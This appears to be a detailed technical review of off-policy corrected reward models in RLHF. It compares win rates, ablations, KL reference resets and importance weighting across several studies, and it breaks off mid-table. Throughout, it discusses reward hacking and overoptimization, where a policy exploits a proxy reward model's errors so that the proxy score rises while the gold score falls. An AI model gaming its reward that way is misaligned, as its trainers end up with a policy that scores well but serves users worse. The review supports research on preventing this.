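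The table gives the relation between this ratio and the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of ranked response pairs.

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Wen and colleagues call the link positive but weak. A Pearson correlation of 0.64 means a straight-line fit on accuracy explains about 41% of the variation in outcomes under PPO. The last row shows how well accuracy works for choosing a reward model. For each gold model, the policy trained on the most accurate proxy is ranked among the nine, and the score is the average of 1 divided by that rank. Picking at random would give about 0.31, and always picking the second-best policy would give 0.5. Accuracy is therefore useful for choosing a proxy, but it often misses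 the best one. All 90 combinations come from the same ten reward models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent combinations would.

These correlations are hard to apply to off-policy correction, because flipping labels at random damages a reward model more or less everywhere, whereas drift produces errors concentrated in the text that the policy has moved towards. RewardBench is also a fixed test set. Wen and colleagues tried test responses sampled from the model used for optimization, but this didn't consistently help. The rank correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, and fell for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. Those responses appear to come from Llama 3 8B before any optimization, so the result is weak evidence about accuracy on a policy that has already drifted.

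In a more relevant experiment, Wen and colleagues sorted responses by gold score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome better when the chosen response came from near the top and the rejected one from the middle. For best-of-n, it predicted the outcome better when the chosen response was middling and the rejected one poor. The researchers suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so the proxy's ability to distinguish good responses from very good ones matters more. This supports OCRM's idea that a reward model should be accurate where the policy ends up. It also means that a gain in overall accuracy could be of little use if it came from comparisons elsewhere in the ranking.

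### The same accuracy with different overoptimization

In the simplest model of proxy error, accuracy would tell us everything. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. When optimization raises the proxy score, the gold score rises by a fixed fraction of that amount on average. Wen and colleagues relate this fraction to accuracy numerically, but it also has a simple formula. For accuracy A, it is

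sin²(π(A − ½)).

In this model, about a tenth of any proxy gain is real at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and about nine tenths at 90%, so even a modest improvement in accuracy could be valuable. However, the model can't produce a decline in the gold score, because the real fraction of the gain is never negative.

The best-of-n experiments didn't always follow this pattern. Gold scores barely fell with more optimization when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but they fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies when it was trained with 15% of the labels flipped. Some of those proxies were about as accurate as the ones in the first case. Wen and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone may not predict how much overoptimization will occur. This could be partly because a few responses with hugely inflated scores hardly affect accuracy, but optimization tends to select them.

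The scale of the scores also affects optimization. Dividing every proxy score by 100 wouldn't change the accuracy, but in PPO with a fixed KL penalty, the penalty would then outweigh the reward and the policy would barely change.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that stayed reliable during training but helped the policy less than it could have. The reward was a judge model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. Because the questions had an answer key, the experimenters could check the reward on all 25,600 answers that a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, produced in each run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the policy showed no sign of exploiting the judge. The judge's probabilities also tracked correctness about twice as closely as those of a more conventional judge.

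In 57% of the groups of eight answers used for training, the answers were either all right or all wrong. These groups gave the policy almost no usable signal under either judge, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* cites this to explain why the better reward only partly led to a better policy. The experiment doesn't involve preference pairs or importance weights, and 100 steps may be too few for the policy to drift much, but the same problem could arise with reweighted reward models. Gold scores for summaries rarely tie exactly, but if a policy writes nearly the same summary every time, the scores from even an accurate reward model will differ little.

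## How much gold reward does correction add in PPO and GRPO training?

For language models, the evidence for correction comes from the gold-judged win rates of the trained policies. Ackermann and colleagues trained four language models with and without OCRM. The corrected policy had a higher win rate in all six comparisons, by 3 to 28 percentage points, but only one comparison has repeated runs.

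### The training loop

OCRM trains the policy in m rounds, each with four steps:

1. Calculate a weight for every labelled pair from the current policy's and the SFT policy's probabilities, and train a new reward model on the weighted pairs.
2. Make a copy of the current policy the reference for the KL penalty.
3. Train the policy against the new reward model for k updates.
4. Reset the value network and the optimizer.

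In the first round, the current policy is the SFT policy, so every weight is 1 and the round is ordinary RLHF. A run with m = 2 therefore contains one correction, and a run with m = 3 contains two.

The second step follows from the purpose of the KL penalty, which is to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. If the new reward model is accurate near the current policy, the penalty should keep the policy there instead of near the SFT policy. The penalty also restarts from zero in each round, so the policy can end up much further from the SFT policy than with a fixed reference. The denominator of the weights stays the same because the labelled pairs still come from the SFT policy.

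The resets only clear out what is left over from the old reward model. PPO compares the reward for each response with the value network's prediction, and those predictions are wrong once a new reward model with a different zero point takes over. The optimizer, AdamW, keeps running averages of past gradients, which came from the old reward. GRPO has no value network and instead compares the reward for each response with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

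In theory, the reward model needs retraining after every policy update. That would take far too much compute, so Ackermann and colleagues retrain it after every k = 100,000 samples (responses generated by the policy). Retraining more often, at k = 50,000 and k = 25,000, led to lower gold scores, even at the same KL divergence. They suggest this is probably because the value network is still inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples after a reset. That is plausible, but it means these experiments can't confirm the theory's prediction that a more recent correction works better.

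### The experiments

The two tasks are summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and answering short instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating the training of chatbots on human feedback. Ackermann and colleagues removed AlpacaFarm's few long examples to save computing time, which left queries of at most 512 tokens and answers of at most 106.

For each policy, the SFT model was trained for one pass through the examples and then generated the 278,496 pairs of responses that the Skywork gold model labelled. The proxy reward model starts from the SFT model's parameters, so it is the same size as the policy. But the largest policy, Pythia 6.9B, was trained against a reward model built from Pythia 1B because memory was limited. It was trained with GRPO, and all the others with PPO.

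On the summarization task, the PPO baseline and three rounds of OCRM both trained on 300,000 samples, while two rounds of OCRM used 200,000. Ackermann and colleagues used the same KL penalty strength, β, with and without correction, and didn't tune it for OCRM. A later sweep showed that PPO with Pythia 1B would have done somewhat better with a weaker penalty.

The table gives the gold-judged win rates in percent. The last column is the net share of the prompts the baseline lost that three rounds of OCRM turned into wins.

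| Task and policy | SFT policy | PPO or GRPO | OCRM, m = 2 | OCRM, m = 3 | Gain at m = 3 | Losses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 17.8 ± 4.5 | 62.9 ± 2.7 | 71.4 ± 2.9 | 73.6 ± 1.7 | 10.7 | 29% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 9.1 | 47% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 | 28.1 | 53% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO) | 27.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 | 14.9 | 42% |
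| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 | 3.2 | 4% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 | 3.4 | 10% |

### How solid are the gains?

The first row is the best evidence. It averages three runs, each with its own SFT model and labelled pairs, and the ± figures are standard deviations. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 10.7-point gain is roughly 5 to 16 points. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but with only three runs, its size is quite uncertain.

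Every other row compares single runs. The chatbot results alone can't support the claim in Ackermann and colleagues' abstract that OCRM is significantly better than standard methods on both summarization and chatbot data. If chatbot runs vary as much as the Pythia 1B summarization runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 3 points, which is about the size of each chatbot gain. With Pythia 1B, the third round even lowered the win rate slightly.

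The largest gain needs caution for a different reason. PPO with Pythia 2.8B won only 47.3% of its comparisons, far less than the smaller Pythia 1B and less than the 64.8% that the same 2.8B model reached with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains the policy on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. The low win rate may be due to chance or poor tuning, since the run reused the KL penalty chosen for the 1B model. Excluding this run lowers the average gain on summaries from 15.7 points to 11.6.

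The results also show no sign of the pattern that the misspecification argument suggests, in which larger reward models benefit less from correction. The smallest summarization gain came with a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model and the largest with a 2.8-billion-parameter one. With only four comparisons, two model families and one odd baseline, this isn't strong evidence either way.

Win rates don't directly measure how much gold reward OCRM adds. Ackermann and colleagues report average gold scores only for some extra summarization runs with Pythia 1B. In one of these, PPO finished at −8.62, two rounds of OCRM at −7.56, and three rounds at −7.28. Three rounds therefore scored 1.34 points higher than PPO, and the win rate rose from 59.6% to 71.7%. In another, two rounds of OCRM raised the score from −7.92 to −6.83 and the win rate from 64.4% to 74.4%. In both cases, each point of gold reward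 corresponded to about 9 percentage points of win rate, so the three-run gain of 10.7 percentage points probably corresponds to about 1.2 points of gold reward.

A difference of this size can be hard to see in the text. For the post about the dog that ate a chocolate bar, the PPO summary by Pythia 2.8B scored −9.43 and the OCRM summary −7.06. Both mention the dog, the chocolate and the unconcerned father. The OCRM summary describes a wrecked room, which is closer to the post than the destroyed desk in the PPO summary. It also ends by saying that the writer would appreciate advice. The higher gold reward could come from the better detail, the polite ending, or both.

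On the chatbot task, win rates may understate the gain. On a question about the difference between machine learning and deep learning, the Qwen policy's answer scored 1.64 after PPO and 6.69 after OCRM. The reference answer scored −4.88, so both answers count as wins, and the win rate doesn't reflect the 5-point difference between them. This is a single example, and the paper gives no average gold scores for the chatbot policies.

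### When the gain appears

Ackermann and colleagues plot the gold score during training for the three Pythia 1B summarization runs. PPO and OCRM perform the same until 100,000 samples because the first round of OCRM is ordinary PPO. OCRM then switches to its first corrected reward model, and its gold score climbs while plain PPO's stagnates.

The shaded 95% confidence intervals on these curves are too narrow. They come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly samples the runs with replacement and averages each sample. With three runs, 1 sample in 27 (3.7%) consists of the lowest run three times. That is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so a standard bootstrap interval stretches from the lowest run to the highest. For a symmetric distribution, that range contains the true average only 75% of the time.

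The timing is consistent with an outdated reward model limiting PPO. But, as in the two-dimensional experiment, the reward model isn't the only thing that changes at that moment. The KL reference changes too, and this could well explain the improvement. A policy can stop improving because the penalty for moving further from the SFT policy has grown as fast as the reward for doing so, and moving the reference removes that obstacle regardless of the reward model.

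These runs also show a mild form of overoptimization, since PPO's gold score plateaued but didn't collapse. OCRM's advantage here is that its gold score kept improving with further training.

### More rounds, more time, less variety

In the main experiments, win rates were still rising when training stopped, so Ackermann and colleagues continued one Pythia 1B summarization run to five rounds. They report times for the earlier rounds on eight A100 GPUs. The last column is based on the assumption that the extra rounds took as long.

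| Training | Win rate | Gain over the row above | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.7% | | 549 minutes |
| OCRM, m = 2 | 68.6% | 8.9 | 432 minutes |
| OCRM, m = 3 | 71.7% | 3.1 | 653 minutes |
| OCRM, m = 4 | 74.4% | 2.7 | about 874 minutes |
| OCRM, m = 5 | 74.9% | 0.5 | about 1,095 minutes |

The first correction brings more than half of the total gain. The improvement has almost stopped by the fifth round, although half a point in a single run could be noise. The fourth and fifth rounds give OCRM more samples than PPO had in the main experiments, so the fairest comparison is at three rounds.

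With the same number of samples, OCRM took 653 minutes, 19% longer than PPO's 549. Generating responses and updating the policy took 507 minutes in both cases. Each correction adds about 10 minutes for calculating the weights and 42 for training the reward model. PPO could have generated about 60,000 more samples in the extra 104 minutes, but its gold score had already levelled off. Stopping OCRM after two rounds takes about two hours less than the full PPO run and still gives a higher win rate for all four summarization policies.

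Ackermann and colleagues also checked whether the corrected policy gives less varied answers. They had the Qwen chatbot policies answer 256 prompts 20 times each and used a language model to group answers with the same meaning. The 20 answers fell into an average of 11.90 groups after PPO, 11.72 after two rounds of OCRM and 11.31 after three, which is about 5% fewer than after PPO. They give no figure for the SFT policy, so it is unclear how this drop compares with the variety that PPO had already removed.

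### A second test, with a baseline that collapses

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also tests OCRM in an appendix. Its five authors include all three from the OCRM paper. The paper is mainly about an alternative remedy, sign-certified policy optimization (SignCert-PO), which leaves the reward model unchanged and changes how the policy learns from the scores. SignCert-PO estimates the smallest change in the reward model that would turn a response from better than average into worse than average, and gives the response less influence on the policy when that change is small.

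The method builds on Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses. The advantage A of a response is its proxy score minus the group's average score, and training makes the response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The last layer of the reward model calculates the score from a list of numbers h that represents the response. With h̄ for the group's average of h, the smallest change to that layer's parameters that would flip the sign of A has the size

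Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

SignCert-PO multiplies each response's advantage A by 1 − ε/Δ. A response whose Δ is twice ε keeps half of its advantage, while one whose Δ is half of ε has its advantage reversed. The setting q determines ε. At q = 0.4, 40% of the responses in each batch have a Δ below ε, so the policy learns the opposite of what the proxy's scores imply for them.

SignCert-PO, the modified policy update, kept the proxy's accuracy near 60%, whereas accuracy fell towards 50% in ordinary training with Dr.GRPO. The researchers also tried different values of q on summaries with Pythia 1B. The table gives averages over three runs.

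| Training | Average policy-sample accuracy | Final win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | 52.9% | 21.0% |
| SignCert-PO, q = 0.1 | 60.6% | 20.3% |
| SignCert-PO, q = 0.2 | 60.3% | 30.1% |
| SignCert-PO, q = 0.3 | 62.1% | 49.8% |
| SignCert-PO, q = 0.4 | 62.8% | 60.0% |
| SignCert-PO, q = 0.5 | 64.6% | 53.4% |

At q = 0.1, accuracy was nearly 8 points higher than under Dr.GRPO, but the win rate was no better. Between q = 0.4 and q = 0.5, accuracy rose while the win rate fell. The accuracies were measured on different policies' responses, so they don't compare the reward models on equal terms. Still, the results are a reason for caution about OCRM, because the argument for it assumes that a more accurate reward model leads to a better policy.

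For the OCRM test, the researchers retrained the reward model every 100,000 samples during a run of 300,000, which matches the schedule for m = 3. These are the final win rates on summaries with Pythia 1B:

| Training | Without OCRM | With OCRM (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% ± 5.4 | 57.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% ± 2.0 | 62.3% |

OCRM added 36.6 points to Dr.GRPO, more than three times its gain over PPO with the same language model and gold model. That gain is far too large to be a difference between random seeds, but the 2.3 points OCRM added to SignCert-PO could easily be. SignCert-PO alone beat Dr.GRPO with OCRM by 2.4 points, which is just as uncertain, and the researchers had chosen q by gold win rate on the evaluation prompts.

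### Why the baseline is so low

Dr.GRPO's final win rate of 21.0% is barely above the SFT policy's 15.7%, whereas PPO reached 62.9% in the OCRM paper. Dr.GRPO learned the task at first, and its win rate peaked at 55.8% on average before falling by more than half. This is severe overoptimization, and several differences between the two setups probably contributed.

The reward model was trained on less data, about 116,000 labelled pairs compared with 278,496. When the researchers generated five times as many pairs and retuned the KL penalty, Dr.GRPO's final win rate was 63.3%, almost the same as PPO's in the OCRM paper. The amount of data therefore seems to explain much of the difference, although the win rate was only 55.3% with ten times as many pairs. The researchers did only one run with each of these larger datasets.

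The policy also trained for a long time (2,000 steps) with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01), and its gold score began to fall at a KL divergence of about 100. The researchers chose this β from six values by gold win rate, but they tested nothing between 0.01 and 0.1, and a value in that range might have prevented the collapse. The PPO experiments used β = 0.05, but that value doesn't carry over to GRPO because the two methods apply the penalty differently. Group size made little difference. Dr.GRPO finished at 26.2% with four responses per prompt and 23.2% with sixteen.

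Most of OCRM's gain over this baseline comes from avoiding the collapse, since its 57.6% is only 1.8 points above Dr.GRPO's average peak. Avoiding the collapse is still valuable, because nobody could reliably stop at that peak in practice. But the OCRM paper reports a different benefit, in which PPO had levelled off and OCRM raised the policy well above that level.

The two runs may also have had different lengths. The 21.0% for Dr.GRPO matches the figure in the paper's main results, which is from after 2,000 steps. The listed batch settings imply at least 256 responses per step, or 512,000 in total. If a "sample" means one response, as in the OCRM paper, the OCRM run stopped at 300,000 responses. Some of OCRM's advantage could then come from stopping before the point where the baseline finished collapsing.

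### Which version of OCRM was it?

The appendix of *Mitigating Reward Hacking* describes OCRM as retraining the reward model "on on-policy completions", meaning responses from the current policy. The published method instead reuses the old pairs and changes only their weights, which the paper's main text correctly describes as importance weighting. The appendix gives no values for η or α and no indication of whether the KL reference moved.

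If the researchers did sample new responses, the gold model or some other source must have labelled them. The 57.6% would then measure the value of fresh data, not the effect of reweighting. It seems more likely that the researchers used the original method and described it loosely, since they include its inventors and the retraining schedule is the same. The inventors' involvement also means that the result isn't an independent replication.

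## How much of the gain comes from the weights themselves?

OCRM's second round introduces a new reward model, importance weights, a new KL reference, and a fresh value network and optimizer, so the win rates in the main experiments reflect all of these changes together. To separate their effects, Ackermann and colleagues ran two ablations, which leave out part of the method. Most of the improvement appeared without the importance weights.

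### Taking the method apart

Both ablations train Pythia 1B on Reddit summaries and use the first reward model throughout. "PPO + Reset" only resets the value network and the optimizer. "PPO + New KL" uses a recent copy of the policy as the reference for the KL penalty. Each row of the table reports a single run. The last two columns show the row's gain in win rate over PPO as a share of OCRM's gain.

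| Training | Win rate | Gold score | Share of the gain at m = 2 | Share of the gain at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 | | |
| PPO + Reset | 60.0% | −8.41 | 4% | 3% |
| PPO + New KL | 67.5% | −7.71 | 88% | 65% |
| OCRM, m = 2 | 68.6% | −7.56 | 100% | 74% |
| OCRM, m = 3 | 71.7% | −7.28 | | 100% |

Moving the reference point gained 7.9 percentage points, which is about 88% of the 9.0-point gain from OCRM with one correction and 65% of the 12.1-point gain with two. The shares are similar for gold scores, at 86% and 68%.

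The fair comparison depends on how long the New KL run lasted, but the OCRM paper doesn't report the run's length or number of resets. If the run stopped at 200,000 samples after moving the reference once, the matching OCRM run is m = 2, and the new reward model added only 1.1 points. If it moved the reference twice in 300,000 samples, the matching run is m = 3, and the new reward models added 4.2 points.

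The New KL run may also have kept its old value network, since Ackermann and colleagues mention only the change to the KL term. If it did, some of the remaining gain could come from restarting the value network, which on its own raised the gold score by 0.21 points. Adding the 0.91 points from the new reference gives 1.12, slightly more than the 1.06 that OCRM gained at m = 2, so the new reward model may have contributed nothing. However, the two effects may not simply add up, and the 0.21 points could be chance.

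### Moving the reference without reweighting

The New KL ablation uses the same technique as the "reference resets" in ProRL, a method for long reinforcement-learning runs that appeared at about the same time. In their 2026 follow-up, Ackermann and colleagues tested reference resets on their own. They again used Reddit summaries, the Skywork gold model and 278,496 labelled pairs, but trained with Dr.GRPO instead of PPO. They fitted one reward model at the start, without weights, and kept it throughout. During training they changed only the KL reference, resetting it to the current policy every 200 steps.

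The table shows the gold-judged win rates. The last column repeats OCRM's PPO results, which come from a different training setup. None of these models were trained with GRPO.

| Policy | GRPO | GRPO with resets | Gain from resets | OCRM, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | 15.9 | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | 7.9 | 75.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | 16.1 | |
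| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | −0.5 | 89.6% |

For both Pythia models, resets alone reached a higher win rate than OCRM. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the algorithms, penalty strengths and training lengths differ, and the follow-up doesn't include OCRM as a baseline. They still show that a single unweighted reward model can produce a gain as large as OCRM's. But resets didn't improve the larger Qwen model under GRPO, while OCRM raised its win rate from 80.5% to 89.6% under PPO.

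The simplest explanation for the gains is that resets weaken the KL penalty. For a fixed reward R, the policy with the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

π(response) ∝ π_SFT(response) · exp(R(response)/β).

If training reaches this policy, resets the reference to it and restarts with the same reward, the next optimum has another factor of exp(R/β). After k periods the exponent is kR/β, the same as after a single period with a penalty of β/k. Three periods at β = 0.3 should therefore end at the same policy as one period at β = 0.1.

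Ackermann and colleagues tested this prediction with Pythia 1B. After 1,200 steps, a run with resets at β = 0.3 and one without resets at β = 0.06 had similar proxy scores, roughly as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold score. No constant β matched the resets. Keeping the SFT policy as the reference and lowering the penalty to β/i in period i worked better than a constant penalty, but still not as well as the resets. The result therefore seems to depend on the path training takes as well as on the optimum of the objective.

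### Do resets make the reward model more accurate?

Ackermann and colleagues think resets help even though the reward model never changes, because resets lead the policy to regions where the model makes smaller errors.

The argument starts from sharp maxima, where a small change to the policy's parameters makes the proxy score drop steeply. Suppose the true reward can change by at most L per unit of distance between two responses. For two responses within a distance δ of each other, the true rewards then differ by at most Lδ. If the proxy scores differ by more than some larger amount K, the proxy must be exaggerating. When such pairs make up a share P of what the policy writes, the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

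2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P.

With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess loss is about 0.013. A policy at a flat maximum should produce fewer of these exaggerated pairs. This prediction assumes that the policy draws its responses from a normal distribution, and the whole argument requires a distance between responses. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that neither carries over directly to language models.

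They therefore also tracked the proxy's loss on the policy's own samples during a Pythia 1B run with resets. Soon after each reset, the gradient norm (the size of the policy's updates) jumped and the proxy score rose quickly. Once the score levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the loss all fell. As a result, each new period began with a reward model that fitted the policy's outputs better than it had a little earlier.

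A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better rankings, though. Suppose a reward model ranks pairs at chance, and its scores for the two responses in each pair differ by 2 points. Its average loss is 1.13. If the policy's responses become more alike and the difference shrinks to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.72 but the accuracy stays at 50%. The follow-up doesn't report ranking accuracy with or without resets, but at the same loss, the runs with resets reached higher gold scores than the runs without. This suggests that something other than the loss also contributes to the gain.

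Explicit gradient regularization tests more directly whether resets work by making the gradient small. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared gradient norm from the reward that the policy maximizes. To save computation, the training code calculates the gradient, moves the parameters a small distance along it, calculates the gradient again, and uses the difference to estimate the penalty's gradient. If the explanation is right, the penalty should produce a similar benefit without resets.

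On summaries, explicit regularization reached at most 58.4% in single runs with Pythia 1B and the gold model, compared with 62.2% for GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty and 78.1% with resets, though the runs may have had different lengths. Yet in another experiment on the same task, with the smaller Qwen model, strong regularization pushed the proxy's loss below its starting value, which neither resets nor a KL penalty did. Resets seem to have some advantage that the gradient norm doesn't capture.

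The ranking was different on AlpacaFarm, where GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial language model, supplied the labels and judged the results. Over three runs with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the average win rate was 30.4% with an ordinary KL penalty, 30.6% with resets and 32.6% with explicit regularization. Compared with the KL penalty, resets raised the win rate by half a point with the 0.5B model and lowered it by 3.6 points with the 3B model. All of these runs used early stopping, which may hide a benefit that appears only late in training. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that resets explain OCRM's small gains on chatbot answers.

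The follow-up also suggests a different explanation for why OCRM worked better when it retrained the reward model less often. Ackermann and colleagues attributed this to the value network needing time to recover. In the follow-up, less frequent reference resets also gave a better trade-off between gold score and KL divergence, even though those runs used GRPO, which has no value network, and involved no retraining. The earlier pattern could therefore come from the reference resets that accompany each OCRM correction.

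### Retraining without weights: the missing run

In the single-seed ablation, the new reward model adds at most 1.1 to 4.2 points to the gain from the reference reset. It differs from the old reward model in two ways: it was trained with weights, and it comes from a separate training run. The table arranges the summarization runs by reward model and KL reference.

| Reward model in later rounds | Reference stays at the SFT policy | Reference moves |
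|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.6% (60.0% with a value reset) | 67.5% |
| Retrained without weights | no run | no run |
| Retrained with weights | no run | 68.6% (m = 2), 71.7% (m = 3) |

To isolate the effect of the weights, we would compare the bottom-right cell with the one above it. That run would repeat the whole OCRM procedure, including the retraining, the resets and the new KL reference, with every weight equal to 1. Comparing it with New KL would give the effect of retraining alone. The same control makes sense in offline reinforcement learning, where some methods alternate between training a policy and refitting a model of its environment on reweighted data. Turning off the weights while keeping the alternation separates the effect of the weights from that of the alternation.

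Unweighted retraining could help because two reward models trained on the same pairs don't make exactly the same mistakes. By the end of the first round, the policy has learned, over 100,000 samples, to produce responses that the first reward model scores too highly. Some of these scoring errors come from the data or the size of the model, and a second reward model would repeat them. Others depend on chance, such as the order of the pairs during training, and a new model would no longer reward the policy for exploiting them.

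The formula for the optimal policy makes this more precise. In OCRM, each round moves the reference and also replaces the reward, so the factors that accumulate are exp(R₁/β), exp(R₂/β) and exp(R₃/β). After three rounds, the ideal result is

π(response) ∝ π_SFT(response) · exp((R₁ + R₂ + R₃)/β).

This is the policy that would result from training once on the average of the three reward models, with a KL penalty of β/3. If every round reached its optimum, then, OCRM would be equivalent to training on an ensemble. Averaging leaves shared errors unchanged but cuts the variance of independent errors to a third. Coste and colleagues had already found that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimization without importance weights.

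In practice, the rounds stop before reaching the optimum, and the follow-up's experiments show that the formula can miss real differences in gold score. The retrained reward models are also similar, because they start from the same SFT model and are trained on the same pairs, so the benefit from averaging might be small. But a benefit of about one point of win rate would be enough to explain the gap between New KL and OCRM at m = 2.

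### How unequal are the weights?

The weights in the main experiments are flattened and capped, so they can't exceed about 1.002, and a pair's weight falls to 0.90 only if the pair becomes e¹⁰⁰ times less likely. OCRM is therefore close to the missing unweighted control.

Removing the cap would change little. Raw weights average 1 over the SFT policy's pairs, so at most one pair in t can have a weight above t. Among 278,496 pairs, we would expect at most about 13 to have a raw weight above e¹⁰, and an exponent of 0.001 reduces e¹⁰ to 1.01. Any effect of the weights must therefore come almost entirely from giving slightly less weight to pairs that the policy has moved away from.

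An exponent of 0.001 would have almost no effect in the earlier example, in which a reward model could only score summaries by length. Full weights moved the fitted slope from about +0.15 to −0.15. With an exponent of 0.001, the long pairs would count as 1.009% of the data instead of 1%, and the slope would move by 0.00003, about a hundredth of a percent of the change that full weights produced.

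Probability ratios for whole texts can be far more extreme than in that example, so the spread of the log weights matters. If the log weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the effective sample size after flattening is a fraction

e^(−η²s²)

of the dataset. The OCRM paper doesn't report the spread. For log-normal weights that average 1, the KL divergence for a pair is s²/2, so a policy 20 nats from the SFT policy, or 40 nats per pair, would have a spread of about 9 nats. The real spread could be larger, because training can make some SFT responses extremely unlikely. The table therefore also uses a generous 50 nats. The two columns of effective sample sizes are calculations from these assumed spreads, and the gold scores and win rates are measurements from single OCRM runs with m = 2 and α = 1, which means no cap.

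| Flattening exponent η | Effective sample size, spread of 9 nats | Effective sample size, spread of 50 nats | Gold score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unweighted) | 100% | 100% | no run | no run |
| 0.001 | 99.99% | 99.8% | −6.88 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 99.9% | 98% | −7.36 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 78% | −6.87 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 93% | 11% | −7.12 | 72.2% |
| PPO | | | −7.92 | 64.4% |

The effective sample size of 11% at η = 0.03 depends heavily on the assumed shape of the log-weight distribution. If the log weights instead had an exponential tail on the low side, with the same spread of 50 nats, it would be 64%. The values for η = 0.001 and 0.003 hardly depend on the shape.

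The win rates show no trend as η increases. A straight line through them falls by about a third of a point for each tenfold increase in η, which is negligible given how much they scatter. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that η has a noticeable effect and that every tested value improves on PPO. Every value does improve on PPO, but all of these runs also moved the KL reference. They beat PPO by 8.3 points on average, and in the other ablation, moving the reference alone raised the win rate by 7.9 points.

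The biggest difference, 4.3 points, is between the policies for η = 0.001 and η = 0.003. Both settings leave the weights nearly equal even with a spread of 50 nats, so the two reward models had almost the same training objective. The gap is most likely due to variation between runs, and it is larger than the highest estimate of what the new reward models contributed in the ablation.

Restoring the cap at η = 0.001 changed the win rate from 74.3% to 74.4%. Ackermann and colleagues accept that using both the cap and the exponent is redundant, and kept both mainly to avoid rerunning everything.

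The paper recommends choosing η so that the weight is roughly the geometric mean of the token-by-token probability ratios. For 106 tokens, that means an exponent of about 0.009, but the main experiments used 0.001. The nearest value in the table, 0.01, gave the same win rate on summaries as 0.001. The rule may be reasonable, but this sweep can't show whether it works better than almost no weighting.

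The calculation applies η to the probability ratio of the whole response, as the published formula does. If the code also averaged the log probabilities over tokens, as Ackermann and colleagues did for the competing method weighted preference optimization, the weights would be even flatter. Dividing a spread of 50 nats by 106 would leave less than half a nat, and even η = 0.03 would then give an effective sample size of over 99.9%.

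### The case for the weights

OCRM beat both of its ablations on win rate and gold score, and its third round improved on its second. Even if the new reward models added nothing, OCRM would lead New KL at m = 2 in about half of such comparisons. The lead at m = 3 is larger, but it is weaker evidence because New KL was not also run for 300,000 samples.

OCRM also did better on the larger Qwen model, adding 9.1 points to the win rate on summaries, while resets without retraining left it unchanged. The GRPO baseline was already slightly better than the PPO baseline, so there may have been less for resets to fix. If that isn't the reason, the gain seems to need a new reward model, though not necessarily a weighted one.

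Weak weights can also affect a fit more than their size suggests. For small η, a flattened weight is approximately 1 + η · log w. Once we rescale the weights to average 1, the reward model's training loss becomes

ordinary average loss + η · Cov(log w, loss),

where Cov is the covariance over the labelled pairs. The extra term penalizes a reward model whose errors fall on pairs that the current policy would still write. With η = 0.001 and a spread of 50 nats, a pair one standard deviation above the average log weight counts about 10% more than a pair one standard deviation below. The pull is small but consistent, and it points in the direction that the theory recommends. If two reward models fit the data almost equally well, it could decide between them. It also costs almost nothing in precision, and Shimodaira's analysis already favoured weights between raw and equal for samples of moderate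 size.

However, the extra term in the same formula is proportional to η, so an exponent of 0.01 should pull the reward model about ten times as hard as 0.001, with little loss of effective sample size. If the smaller pull improved the policy, the larger one should have produced a visibly different result, but both win rates were 74.3%. The benefit may already have been complete at 0.001, or an unlucky run may have hidden a real improvement at 0.01. We would also expect equal win rates if the weights made no difference.

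Setting the exponent to 0 would have directly tested how much of the gain comes from the weights, because it turns OCRM into unweighted retraining and changes nothing else. By Ackermann and colleagues' timings, a run with m = 2 takes about seven hours on eight A100 GPUs, and leaving out the weights would save ten minutes.

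## How far do the findings depend on the experimental setup?

OCRM as a whole beat PPO or GRPO in every comparison that Ackermann and colleagues ran, whatever the source of the gain. But nearly all their experiments used small models, short texts and one gold model, and they ran most settings only once. Before comparing settings, we need to know how much results can vary between runs of the same experiment.

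### What a single run can show

The OCRM paper contains several results for Pythia 1B on Reddit summaries with the same settings, and they differ by 5 or 6 points.

| Experiment | PPO | OCRM, m = 2 | OCRM, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
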